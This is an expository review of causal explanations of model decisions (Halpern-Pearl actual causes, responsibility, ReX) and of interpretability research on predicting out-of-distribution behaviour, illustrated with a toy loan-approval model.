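To name the feature that caused an output, we need a test for causation. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) starts from the but-for test used in law, under which one event is a cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first. To apply this test to a model, we rerun it with other values of one feature and keep the other features fixed. If any of those values changes the output, the feature is a but-for cause.

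B's income passes the test because the model approves B at an income of 30. B's debt fails because no level of debt leads to approval while the income stays at 28. Income is the only cause under this test, so "because of your income" is the right answer. The same answer holds for C.

A has an income of 25 and a debt of 25. If we raise the income to 50, the model still refuses because of the debt. If we cut the debt to 5, the model still refuses because of the income. Neither feature is a but-for cause, so by the but-for test nothing in A's application caused the refusal, which can't be right.

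Philosophers illustrate the problem with two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have shattered even without Suzy's throw. Her throw therefore fails the but-for test, but almost everyone would call it the cause.

*The Philosophy of X in XAI* (McDonnell, 2023) describes a loan decision with the same structure. A system rejects an applicant, P, and the lender explains that P's employment contract is too short. The lender does not mention that the system would have rejected P anyway because of P's ethnicity, a bias it learned from historical data. Refusing a loan because of ethnicity is illegal in at least Germany and the United States. P may get a longer contract and apply again, but the system will still reject the application, and the discrimination stays hidden.

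McDonnell's main remedy is to spell out the contrast. If P asks "why did the system reject me rather than accept me?", the short contract is not a sufficient answer, because P would have needed both a longer contract and, absurdly, a different ethnicity to be accepted. In a case like this, naming one cause does not explain the contrast. This is awkward for single-cause explanations, since both of Miller's findings were supposed to support them: people want one or two causes, and they want to know why this happened rather than that.

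McDonnell also recommends citing robust causes, which would still produce the effect in many other circumstances. This advice would not have helped P, because in the case as described, a short contract leads to rejection whatever the applicant's ethnicity. The short contract is therefore a robust cause, and citing it would still hide the other cause.

### Actual causes

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of "actual cause" that handles such cases. It describes a situation with variables and with equations that fix how some variables depend on others. For the loan model, the variables are income, debt and the output. A set of one or more features, with the values they actually had, is an actual cause of the output if it meets three conditions:

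1. The features did have those values, and the model did return that output.
2. A change to the features would have changed the output, under some permitted setting of the other variables.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

The last condition removes irrelevant parts from a proposed cause. Halpern's example is a smoker who starts a fire with a dropped cigarette and also happens to sneeze. Without this condition, the cigarette and the sneeze together would count as a cause of the fire.

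Halpern and Pearl's original 2001 definition and their 2005 update allow us to test one feature while supposing that another had a value it did not actually have. If we suppose that A's debt was 10, the model refuses at A's actual income of 25 and approves at 50, so low income is a cause. If we suppose instead that A's income was 50, the same reasoning makes high debt a cause, so each feature is a cause by itself.

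The update was a response to an odd case in which one person loads a gun that a second person never fires, while a third person shoots a prisoner dead. Under the original definition, loading the unused gun is a cause of the death. The update prevents this by also requiring that the outcome still occur when only some of the imagined settings apply. A's result stays the same because an income of 25 leads to refusal at any level of debt.

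Halpern's 2015 modification is stricter because it lets us hold other variables only at their actual values. With debt held at 25, A would be rejected at any income, so low income is not a cause, and neither is high debt. Changing both does lead to approval, so the pair is the cause and each feature is only "part of a cause".

Halpern gives an argument for each result. People naturally say that A's low income was a cause, which favours the older versions. But the modified version distinguishes A's case from one in which the model refuses only if income is low and debt is high. In the second case, changing either feature would lead to approval, so each would be a cause by itself. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (2025) blurs this distinction by adopting the convention that a part of a cause is a cause.

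The modified definition becomes simple when a model's features do not influence each other and we consider only inputs and outputs. Changing some features then leaves the others at their actual values, so we don't need to hold them there. A cause is a set of features that would change the output if we changed them together, and none of them could be left out. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, except that the change can be any size.

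The result can change if we include steps between the input and the output. Halpern shows this with a forest fire that lightning and a dropped match were each enough to start, and the same reasoning applies to A. Suppose the bank's program checks income first, and checks debt only if income passes. For A, the debt check never runs. If we hold that fact fixed and raise A's income, the model approves, so income is a cause. Changing the debt makes no difference, so debt is not even part of one. A program might instead run both checks and record whether income alone failed, debt alone failed or both did. The modified definition gives three different results for three descriptions of the same decision:

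| Variables we include | A's low income | A's high debt |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and output only | part of a cause | part of a cause |
| A record of which checks failed | cause | cause |
| An income check, then a debt check only if income passes | cause | neither |

Halpern regards this as a strength because the choice of variables shows what we care about, but it is a weakness for P. If the lender's program checks contracts first and stops before it checks ethnicity, the short contract is the only actual cause. The lender's explanation is then correct under a careful definition of causation but still conceals the discrimination. To find it, someone has to ask what the system would have done with a longer contract.

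### Degrees of responsibility

A bare list of causes does not tell A that a pay rise would be useless. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a number that comes closer. The degree of responsibility of a cause is

1 / (N + 1),

where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. It is 0 for anything that is not a cause. If a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. After a 6–5 win, each of the six has a responsibility of 1.

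For A's income, N is 1, because the output depends on income once the debt is at most 20. The income's degree of responsibility is therefore 1/2, and the same calculation gives 1/2 for A's debt. B's income has a responsibility of 1 and B's debt has 0. A can tell from a score below 1 that fixing this feature alone won't be enough, although "your income was half responsible" sounds odd. McDonnell wants explanations to include something similar, since it matters to an applicant whether there are one, two or three obstacles. One score doesn't identify the other obstacle, so A would need to see both.

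*Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) applies actual causes and responsibility to a classifier using only its inputs and outputs. The responsibility scores describe one decision and don't summarize how the classifier behaves in general.

### Causes in photographs

Researchers have applied these definitions most fully to image classifiers, where a "feature" is a pixel and a single pixel usually matters little. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, use a definition in which an explanation must include at least part of an actual cause and must be enough to produce the output in every situation under consideration. They prove that the first requirement follows from the rest of the definition under certain assumptions, including that the pixels are causally independent, so that covering one does not alter another.

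By this definition, "an income of 25" is a complete and correct explanation of A's refusal, because that income is enough for refusal at any debt. So is "a debt of 25". This is probably the best defence of giving A a single cause, provided A understands that the cause is enough for refusal but not necessarily the only obstacle to approval.

Chockler, Kelly and colleagues built a tool called ReX on the same idea. It looks for a smallest set of pixels that gets the original label when everything else in the picture is masked. An exact search would take far too long, so ReX approximates:

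1. It divides the picture at random into four rectangles and runs the classifier on every combination of them, with the rest masked.
2. It takes a combination that still gets the original label, divides its rectangles again, and continues until the pieces contain fewer than ten pixels.
3. It repeats this from 20 different starting divisions and ranks the pixels by their average score.
4. It adds pixels to a blank picture, highest rank first, until the classifier returns the original label.

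In a picture of a bus with a person standing in front of it, the rear tyre alone was enough to produce the label "bus", but the front tyre alone was not quite enough.

The sets that ReX found for the classifier ResNet-50 averaged between 3% and 4.3% of the picture across four collections of photographs. For a vision transformer, a different type of network, they averaged 14% to 22%. ReX's sets were smaller on average than those from every other tool tested. The comparison partly favored ReX, since the other tools do not look for minimal sufficient sets and the researchers had to extract such sets from their results. A more independent test used photographs with black patches added where they did not affect the label. For ResNet-50, about 97% of the area of ReX's explanations lay outside the patches, compared with 85% to 92% for the other tools.

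Even when a small set is sufficient, the classifier may have used the rest of the picture. One photograph of a starfish contained four separate regions that were each enough for the label, which makes it a case of overdetermination like A's. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports a search through 5,000 photographs for small regions that each kept at least 90% of the classifier's confidence. About 30% of the photographs had more than one such region, even though the regions could share at most one square in a grid of 49.

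In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) conclude that a single explanation "severely limits insight" into a classifier, and they offer a tool that finds several. A single explanation can hide a classifier's use of a wrong cue. In a photograph of a tench, for example, one region sufficient for the classification might show the fish and another the angler's fingers. A developer who saw only the fish would think the classifier was working properly.

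Another response is to require more of each explanation. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) shows how to divide a picture into sufficient and necessary parts. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses "complete" explanations, whose pixels are enough for the label by themselves and whose removal from the original picture changes the label. These are usually larger. In the loan model, if removed values are replaced with the reference applicant's, B's complete explanation would be income alone. A's would be income and debt together, because removing either one leaves the other to cause a refusal. Requiring completeness therefore allows a single-cause explanation for B but not for A, which seems right in both cases.

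### How many causes a counterfactual explanation finds

Baron asks whether explanations based on the nearest altered input, which banks could already give, identify causes. Under Woodward's test, a feature is a cause if some possible intervention on it changes the output while the other features stay fixed. Baron extends this test to groups of features that change together.

On that test, a correct counterfactual explanation always gives some causal information. If changing certain features turns a refusal into an approval, those features are a cause, at least as a group. But the explanation may not list every cause, because the search looks for the nearest change and may miss a feature that would also have altered the output at a more distant value. In the alternative loan model, both income and debt are causes of B's refusal, but the nearest change involves only one of them.

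The omission can be deliberate. Baron imagines a bank that measures distance so that a change of race always counts as further away than a change of income, savings or debt. The search will never return race, even if race was a cause. An honest bank could produce much the same result by limiting its explanations to changes that applicants can make, since nobody can change their race.

Baron proposes giving people two lists. One is guaranteed to contain every cause, and helps a person understand or contest the decision. The other contains small, feasible changes and helps with the next application. To make the list of causes, a program tests each feature alone and then in every combination, at all possible values. A's list would have one entry, showing that income and debt were each part of a single cause. P's would show the same for contract length and ethnicity. The order of the lender's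 checks would not hide this, because Baron's test uses only inputs and outputs.

As written, the procedure would wrongly record B's debt as part of a cause. The debt was not a problem, but changing it together with B's income leads to approval. Adding Halpern's third condition, that no smaller set of features would be enough, would remove the error.

The amount of computation is a more serious difficulty. A model's 20 features can be combined in 1,048,575 ways, each with many possible values, and Baron leaves open whether anyone could compute the full list of causes in practice. The list might also be too long to read, so Baron suggests putting it in a searchable database, whereas people expect one or two causes. The list doesn't rank the causes either, so a person who wanted the main reason would still need something like degrees of responsibility.

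### Whether a model has causes at all

Buijsman's definition of an explanatory rule adapts Woodward's causal account, but *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics* (Buijsman 2026) argues that we should not speak of causes in a model. It gives two reasons. First, researchers define and analyse a trained model as a mathematical function, and numbers do not cause one another. In 2 + 2 = 4, for example, the 2 does not cause the 4. Second, a model is also software, which several philosophers regard as an abstract specification, distinct from any computer that runs it. The computer's chips go through causal processes, but on this view an explanation of the model is about the function.

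If this is right, it undermines the argument from understanding. Baron holds that understanding why something happened requires a true belief about its cause, so nobody could understand a model's output if models contained no causes. Baron also accepts that mathematical objects cannot be causes or effects.

A defender can reply that B is asking about a physical event rather than a function. B wants to know why the bank's system refused an application on a particular day. Someone entered the number 28, a computer processed it, and a refusal appeared. Baron takes this view, treating the model's receiving an input as one type of event and its returning an output as another. Buijsman grants that running the program involves causes, and that the program gives the same answers as the abstract model if the code has no bugs and the hardware works.

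If a faulty chip made the bank's computer refuse the reference applicant, the function would still return "approve", and no feature of the application would explain the refusal. Buijsman takes such malfunctions as a reason to distinguish the model from the machine. But the applicant would want to know about the chip, so the example also supports the defender's view that people are asking about the event.

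Buijsman's own account relies at one point on how a computer runs the model. It replaces causation with counterfactual dependence, which means that a different input would have given a different output. Changes to a model's input meet Woodward's conditions for an intervention once we remove the word "cause" from those conditions. But dependence can run in both directions. Given a suitable measure of distance, we can also say that if the output had been "approve", B's income would have been 30. Nobody would explain B's income by the bank's decision, so the account needs another way to give the explanation a direction. Buijsman uses the order of execution, since any computer that runs the model must process the input before it produces the output. A defender of causal explanations can point out that this order belongs to a causal process.

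For B, the dispute changes little beyond the wording. "Your income caused the refusal" becomes "the refusal depended on your income", and the evidence for both is the same run of the model with an income of 30. For A, it matters more whether we explain the function or the program. A program that checks income first and one that checks debt first compute the same function, so nobody could tell from the function alone which of A's features led to the refusal. The order of the steps distinguishes the two programs, and Buijsman treats that order as inherent to software, so the question can have an answer whether or not we speak of causes. A would have to see the program to learn the answer, and would still need to change both features to get the loan.

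## The case for predicting what the model does on unseen inputs

Every explanation so far has started from a decision the model had already made. Before someone like C applies with an income of 250, the bank may want to know what the model will do with incomes that don't appear in the training data. Some researchers think that being able to predict this is the best sign that we understand a model.

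### Explanations as tolerances

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) start from the ordinary scientific standard that we understand a system when we can predict what it will do under conditions we haven't yet observed. They compare this with engineering, where a well-understood instrument comes with stated tolerances, so its user knows where it may fail. The buyer of a kitchen scale, for example, knows not to weigh a suitcase on it. AI models rarely come with anything similar. If researchers could work out from a model's internals how it treats unfamiliar inputs, they could recommend safe uses and flag likely failures before release.

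A correct general prediction of a model's behavior helps testers choose which inputs to try. Running the model on C gives the exact output, and no study of the model's internals could improve on that, but someone has to think of trying an income of 250. This is easy with two input features. For language models it is much harder, because they accept far more prompts than anyone can test, as Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*.

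Li and colleagues do not require the forecast to be based on a cause. Correlational studies in genetics have linked red hair to how people respond to painkillers, and an anaesthetist could use that link without believing that hair colour affects pain. Similarly, a pattern inside a model may be a useful sign of the rule the model follows even if the pattern does not carry out that rule. Philosophers call this position instrumentalism, the view that a scientific concept is justified if it helps us predict what we observe. It conflicts with Baron's view that understanding requires a true belief about a cause. If Baron is right, we could reliably forecast what a model does without understanding why it does it.

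### Two rules that agree on every training example

To test whether such forecasts are possible, Li and colleagues needed models that behave the same on familiar inputs but differently on unfamiliar ones. They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network used in current language models, to label strings of brackets as true or false. Two rules fit all the training data. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n.

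- **Counting rule:** the string is true if o(n) = c(n), so that it has as many opening as closing brackets.
- **Nesting rule:** the string is true if o(n) = c(n) and also o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j, so that no bracket closes before one has opened.

Half of the training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither. The 1,000 OOD test strings all had equal counts but broke the nesting rule. One such string is "())(":

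| Position | Symbol | Opening so far | Closing so far | Nesting condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | 1 | 0 | holds |
| 2 | ) | 1 | 1 | holds |
| 3 | ) | 1 | 2 | violated |
| 4 | ( | 2 | 2 | holds |

The totals are equal, so the counting rule labels the string true. At the third position the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones, so the nesting rule labels it false. The training data don't determine which rule is correct, so neither answer is "right". Li and colleagues define OOD accuracy as the share of test strings that a model labels false. A model that always follows the nesting rule scores 100%, and one that always counts scores 0%.

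The researchers trained models with one, two or three layers and two or four attention heads per layer, using three strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. For each combination, they trained 15 copies with different random seeds. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings like those in training. On the out-of-distribution strings, the models formed three clusters.

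One cluster followed the counting rule. Of the 270 models, 66 scored exactly 0%, and 61 of those had a single layer. Another cluster leaned towards the nesting rule: 28 models scored at least 90%, and all 28 had two or three layers. Only three models applied the nesting rule without exception.

Nobody had designed the task to produce the remaining cluster. Its 18 models, all with one layer and no weight decay, labelled an OOD string true if its first symbol was an opening bracket and false otherwise. They scored about 55%, because about 55% of the test strings happened to start with a closing bracket. The rules compare as follows:

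| String | Where it could occur | Counting | Nesting | First symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | training | true | true | true |
|)) | training | false | false | true |
|)( | OOD test | true | false | true |
| ))(( | OOD test | true | false | false |

The second row shows that these models cannot have used the first-symbol rule on familiar strings, because it would have mislabelled half of the false ones. They applied it only to unfamiliar strings. Many other one-layer models seemed to go through a first-symbol phase during training, so Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and the models learned to suppress it only where mistakes were penalised. Similarly, the loan model's rule about incomes above 200 has no effect on familiar applicants but decides the outcome for C.

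The clusters are less tidy than this may suggest. By the researchers' criterion, only 53% of the models had settled stably near one of the two designed rules by the end of training, and three-layer models varied widely. In the most extreme case, changing only the random seed altered out-of-distribution accuracy by more than 90 percentage points.

### Forecasting the rule from attention

Li and colleagues then tried to tell from familiar strings alone which rule a model would follow on unfamiliar ones. They looked at attention heads, the components through which a transformer combines information from different positions. At each position, a head assigns weights to the symbols it can draw on, and symbols with larger weights contribute more. They examined the weights at the end-of-string marker, where the model produces its label.

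A head "tracks violations" in a string if some threshold separates the weights on violating positions from the weights on all the others. In "())(", the weight on the third bracket would have to be higher than the other three weights, or lower than all of them. If a head did this for at least 80% of the strings that contained both kinds of position, the researchers called it hierarchical. Most hierarchical heads were of two types:

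- **Violation-detecting heads** always put more weight on violations. In "())(", such a head favours the third bracket.
- **Sign-matching heads** favour violations only if the last symbol is itself a violation. The last symbol of "())(" is not, so such a head favours the other three brackets.

The forecast was that a model with at least one hierarchical head on familiar strings would follow the nesting rule on unfamiliar (OOD) ones. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head labelled most OOD strings false, as forecast. But about a third of the models that labelled most OOD strings false had no such head, so the forecast missed them.

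A stricter test was run on models that had not been used to set up the forecast. It measured the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen nesting model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen model of another kind. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Basis of the forecast | Other models with the same settings available | No other models with the same depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
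| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of attention weights | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

If we already know how similar models turned out, we can forecast better from the training settings than from the model's internals. Internals are useful when the settings are new, which is closer to the position of a bank with one model, although forecasts with an AUROC of 0.73 can still often be wrong. The researchers also learned that hierarchical heads go with the nesting rule by comparing hundreds of models, which a bank usually doesn't have.

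### Removing the heads that predicted the rule

If hierarchical heads carried out the nesting rule, disabling them should make a model follow it less. Li and colleagues tested this by ablation, removing or disabling part of a model to see what changes. They forced every attention head to spread its weight evenly over all earlier symbols.

Models with violation-detecting heads then scored lower on the OOD strings, as expected, but models with sign-matching heads scored higher. Sign-matching heads therefore made the models follow the nesting rule less, even though they tend to occur with it. Disabling one head at a time produced smaller effects in the same directions, as did replacing each head's weights with its average pattern.

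The result is less striking because the researchers had classified the heads whose removal raised OOD accuracy as sign-matching from their behaviour on OOD strings. A forecast has to use heads classified on familiar strings, and removing those tended to lower OOD accuracy for both types. This may be partly because a quarter of the sign-matching heads switch behaviour on OOD strings and consistently favour violations there. The OOD-classified heads were also associated with nesting, so a sign of a rule can suppress the rule, but this doesn't hold in general for the heads used for the forecasts.

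The ablations reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average. Across models, the effect on familiar strings was only weakly correlated with the effect on unfamiliar ones (0.24, where 1 would be a perfect relation). Li and colleagues suggest that models contain backup components that make up for a missing part on familiar inputs but become unreliable elsewhere. If so, a part may matter on unfamiliar inputs even when disabling it changes nothing on familiar ones.

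### Seventy-nine language models

A second experiment used 79 small language models that turn English statements into questions. For example, a model should turn "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" into "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" It could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb (such as "does" or "doesn't") or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. In the training data, these were always the same word.

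The two rules for forming a question give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance." Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", and moving the main auxiliary gives the correct "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" The models differed essentially only in their random seeds. All were perfect on familiar sentences, but they split into two clusters on unfamiliar ones.

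Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that, on at least 80% of familiar sentences, gave the main auxiliary more than a fifth of their weight just before the model began its question. Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head. Among those 59, 76% mostly moved the main auxiliary on unfamiliar sentences, and these made up 85% of all the models that did so. The percentages imply that using these heads to predict which models would mostly move the main auxiliary was right for about 72% of the models. That is only slightly better than guessing that every model would, which would be right for 67%, or about 53 of the 79.

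Disabling these heads changed out-of-distribution accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. The heads neither supported nor suppressed the rule, so a reversal like the one with the brackets is possible but not a general pattern.

### The evidence for causal signals

Huang and colleagues reach a different conclusion about causes. They tried to tell when Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with eight billion parameters, answered unfamiliar prompts incorrectly. One task asks whether an item's price lies between two amounts, such as whether $7 is between $5 and $10. To solve it systematically, a model has to check both that the price is above the lower amount and that it is below the upper one.

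The researchers first locate where the model represents such an intermediate result. They run the model on two prompts, copy part of its internal state from the first run into the second, and search for the part that changes the second answer as the proposed procedure implies. A signal found this way is causal because changing it changes the answer.

The researchers then change the prompt in a way that shouldn't matter, such as writing prices in lira instead of dollars, and the model's accuracy falls from 96% to 91%. To judge one of its answers to a changed prompt, they copy the located part from that run into several runs on familiar prompts that the model answered correctly. If those answers change as they should, the model has probably processed the new prompt in its usual way, and its answer is probably right. The researchers call this counterfactual simulation.

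They compared it with the model's confidence in its own answer and with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to recognise wrong answers from a model's internal state. The probes in this table read parts of the state that the researchers had not chosen for their causal role. The scores are AUROCs, and for confidence and probes the table gives the best version tested:

| Task and change | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
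|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, different currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Which person receives something, different language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts, different language | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Following an instruction, increased length | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Counterfactual simulation performed best in eight of ten out-of-distribution settings, though not in the last one shown here. The elaborate copying procedure is not the only source of the gain. On the currency change, a probe scored 0.69 when it read the causal variables and 0.56 when it read the rest of the state.

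Some signals in early layers had strong causal effects on the answer but were poor indicators of errors, probably because the model computes them correctly even when it goes on to answer incorrectly. The method also needs someone to propose a procedure the model might be following, which is much easier for price ranges than for exam questions on law and algebra.

### Where the two results conflict

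The two studies' findings conflict much less than they appear to, because the studies test different things. Li and colleagues forecast which rule a whole model will follow, using only familiar inputs. Huang and colleagues judge whether one particular answer is correct, using the model's internal activity as it processes the unfamiliar prompt. A signal could work well for one purpose and badly for the other.

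Huang and colleagues conclude that only signals the model uses to produce its answers can reliably indicate what it will do. Li and colleagues offer two counterexamples that conflict with this claim, but neither is decisive. Sign-matching heads do affect the output, although not in the expected direction, so the model is using them. The heads in the English experiment had no measurable effect, but predictions based on them were only slightly better than guessing. If models have backup components, as Li and colleagues suggest, a model may also be using a part even though removing it changes nothing.

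Huang and colleagues and Li and colleagues also disagree about whether a signal's causal role carries over to unfamiliar inputs. Huang and colleagues locate a signal on familiar prompts and rely on it elsewhere, while Li and colleagues found that the effects of ablation on familiar strings are a poor guide to its effects on unfamiliar ones. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports results closer to those of Huang and colleagues. When the places and objects in a model's prompts were replaced with new ones, removing single internal signals had an average effect of 0.79 on the model's raw output scores, compared with 0.89 on the original prompts. The kind of change probably matters, because new nouns leave the task as it was, while the unfamiliar bracket strings are ones on which two rules that had always given the same answer give different answers.

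Later tests have not settled the dispute. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) adapted the methods of Huang and colleagues to models that judge whether programs are correct. They trained predictors of the models' mistakes on programs in one language and tested them on programs in another. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe on causal signals beat the best non-causal predictor by 0.04 AUROC on average. They found no consistent advantage for another model, gpt-oss, or when they trained on one collection of programming problems and tested on another.

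Causal structure has also helped predict how whole models will differ, the question Li and colleagues ask. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, studied 48 image classifiers trained on several styles of picture, such as photographs and paintings. For each class they extracted the "circuit", the small set of connections that produces the classifier's answer. They scored each classifier on how similar the circuits for one class stayed across styles and how much they differed from those for other classes. This score predicted the classifiers' ranking by accuracy on a new style with a correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.73 for accuracy on familiar styles and 0.58 for the best of three measures that compare activations, the numbers a network computes along the way. The method needs training data in several styles, and the researchers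 warn that a high score does not show that any individual prediction is correct.

Researchers would have to test both kinds of signal on the same models and the same unfamiliar inputs to decide between the two views, and the bracket models would suit this well. Suppose a model keeps an internal record of violations. We could copy that record from its run on "()))", which has violations, into its run on "(())", which has none, and change nothing else. A model that tracks nesting should change its answer to false, while a model that counts should still answer true. Both strings are of the familiar kind, so this would give us a causal forecast before we test any OOD string. If it beat the forecast from hierarchical heads on models new to both methods, that would favour Huang and colleagues. If the heads predicted just as well, including heads that ablation and copying could not show the model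 uses, Li and colleagues would be right that a forecast doesn't need to be based on a cause.

Ordinary copying experiments on familiar data might not be enough to show what an internal unit represents. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model trained on texts in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A unit that makes the model choose the masculine form might represent "doctor" or "male". Both readings fit every training sentence, so only a sentence about a female doctor, or a man in another job, could distinguish them. Lee and colleagues regard prediction as the strongest test of an interpretation, and judge that none of four common families of methods yet meets all their standards.

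A larger trial is under way in mathematics. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which entrants receive a problem, a model that solved it and a type of change to the problem, and must predict whether the model will still be right after the change. In early trials with one model, a probe on its internal state predicted this correctly 58% of the time and a method based on its confidence 69%, compared with 50% for guessing.

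### What a user can be told without looking inside

Someone can tell C something useful without access to attention heads. Several simpler kinds of message rely on the training data or on running the model, and C can draw different conclusions from each.

The bank can flag unusual inputs by comparing each application with the model's training data. If the incomes in those data are spread evenly from 10 to 150, their mean is 80 and their standard deviation is about 40. C's income of 250 is then more than four standard deviations above the mean, while no applicant in the training data is more than two away. Many warning systems make a similar comparison using a network's internal representation of the input. Others treat low confidence as a sign that the input is unfamiliar, which can fail badly. In the smooth version of the loan model, the score at an income of 250 would be practically 1,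 the highest possible, so the model would be most confident about the applicants least like those it was trained on. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) cites theorems on the impossibility of detecting out-of-distribution data, so the absence of a warning doesn't guarantee that an input is familiar.

**A stated domain of applicability.** A developer can say in advance which inputs a model is for, instead of warning people one at a time. This is established practice for models that predict from a chemical's structure whether it is toxic. The OECD's 2004 principles for validating such models include a defined domain of applicability. The domain might cover only organic compounds within a certain range of molecular weights, or only chemicals sufficiently similar to those in the training data. Among current practices, this is the closest to the tolerances Li and colleagues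 have in mind.

For the loan model, the bank could state a domain of incomes from 10 to 150 and debts from 0 to 40. These ranges are easy to publish and check, but they can include combinations unlike any past borrower's, such as an income of 140 with a debt of 38. A domain based on similarity to actual borrowers would exclude such combinations but would be harder to explain to applicants.

**A rule with its coverage.** In 2018, Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published Anchors, a method that explains one output with a rule sufficient to produce it in nearly all cases. For an input x and a candidate rule A that x satisfies, it estimates two numbers over a distribution of inputs z:

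precision(A) = P(f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies A)

coverage(A) = P(z satisfies A)

Precision is how often the model returns the same output when the rule holds, and coverage is how often the rule holds. The program starts with an empty rule and adds conditions one at a time, running the model on sampled inputs that meet them. It stops when the samples show, with high confidence, that precision is above a chosen level, such as 95%. Among the rules that meet this level, it selects the one with the widest coverage.

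If incomes are spread evenly from 10 to 150 and debts from 0 to 40, B's anchor would be "income below 30", with a precision of 100% and a coverage of one in seven. B learns that the model would also refuse an applicant with an income of 25, but not what it would do at 35, because an anchor describes only one output and so isn't an explanatory rule. For A, the program could choose between "income below 30" and "debt above 20". It would pick the second because half of all applicants have such a debt, so A would learn nothing about income.

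Reporting a rule's coverage is useful because it shows how widely the rule applies, much as breadth does for an explanatory rule. But coverage is measured only on the sample. For C, the rule "income above 200" is correct, but no one in this sample has such an income, so the rule's coverage is zero and the program has no cases for estimating its precision. "Income above 100" covers some applicants, but the model refuses only half of them. To find C's rule, the program would have to sample incomes outside the training range, and explanation methods that do this have their own problems.

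A model's inputs can change while its outputs look the same as before. Mougan and colleagues propose using feature attribution to watch for this. They compare the attribution scores for new cases with those for familiar cases, and call a difference between the two distributions explanation shift.

The simplest example is a model that adds two features, f(x) = x₁ + x₂. In the training data, x₁ is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and x₂ from 1 to 2. In the new data, the ranges are swapped. The sum still has the same distribution, running from 1 to 3 with an average of 2, so someone who monitored only the outputs would not notice the change.

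The attribution scores do change. For a model of this kind with independent features, the Shapley value, which SHAP estimates, is the feature's coefficient times the difference between its value and its training average. The coefficients here are both 1 and the averages are 0.5 and 1.5. The midpoints of the old and new data therefore compare like this:

| | x₁ | x₂ | Output | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
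|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| New data | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | +1 | −1 |

In all training cases, both scores lie between −0.5 and 0.5. In the new data, the score for x₁ lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and the score for x₂ between −1.5 and −0.5. The two effects cancel in the output but remain visible in the scores.

In this example, a check on either input feature would also have revealed the change. Mougan and colleagues therefore give another, in which each feature keeps its distribution and only the correlation between them rises, from 0 to 0.2. The model had learned to multiply the two features. With 50,000 cases at each correlation, standard tests found no difference in the separate features but a clear difference in the attribution scores. The scores also help to avoid false alarms, because a feature that the model ignores keeps a score of zero even when the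 feature changes.

The bank could use this to notice a change in why it refuses applicants. Suppose it refused 30 of every 100 applicants last year because of debts above 20, and refuses 30 of every 100 this year because of incomes above 200. The refusal rate is the same, but the scores have shifted from debt to income, and someone who looked into the shift would find the unwanted rule. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) applies the same comparison to social groups to check whether a model treats them differently.

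Explanation shift describes a batch of cases, so it would not help C alone. It also does not show by itself that the model has become less accurate, although something like it may be a useful sign. *Understanding Generalization through Decision Pattern Shift* (2026) reports a strong linear relation between how much a network's internal decision patterns change on new data and how much worse it performs there than in training.

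### What to tell applicant C

Suppose another applicant, D, has a debt of 5 and an income of 180, which is above any in the training data. The model approves D and refuses C. The bank could truthfully tell both applicants, "Your income is outside the range this model was trained on," but neither could work out the decision from that message.

The warning would also be the same if the bank switched to the otherwise identical model without the rule about incomes above 200, even though that model would approve C. "This input is unusual" describes only C and the training data, whereas "the model refuses every income above 200" describes the model and would be false of the other one.

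Each message gives C a different reason to act. C learns from the warning that the bank has little evidence about how accurate the model is for people with such incomes, which is a good reason to ask for a human decision. The statement about the model lets C work out that a corrected debt figure or a larger deposit would make no difference, and that the model would also refuse a colleague with an income of 300. User studies would need to test whether people rely less on a model after a warning.

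The bank can work out what to say about the model by running it on incomes above 150 and seeing where the output changes. This takes minutes with two features. With 20 features and only ten values for each, there would be 10²⁰ combinations, so the bank would need some idea of where to look. Forecasts based on a model's internals might one day provide that.

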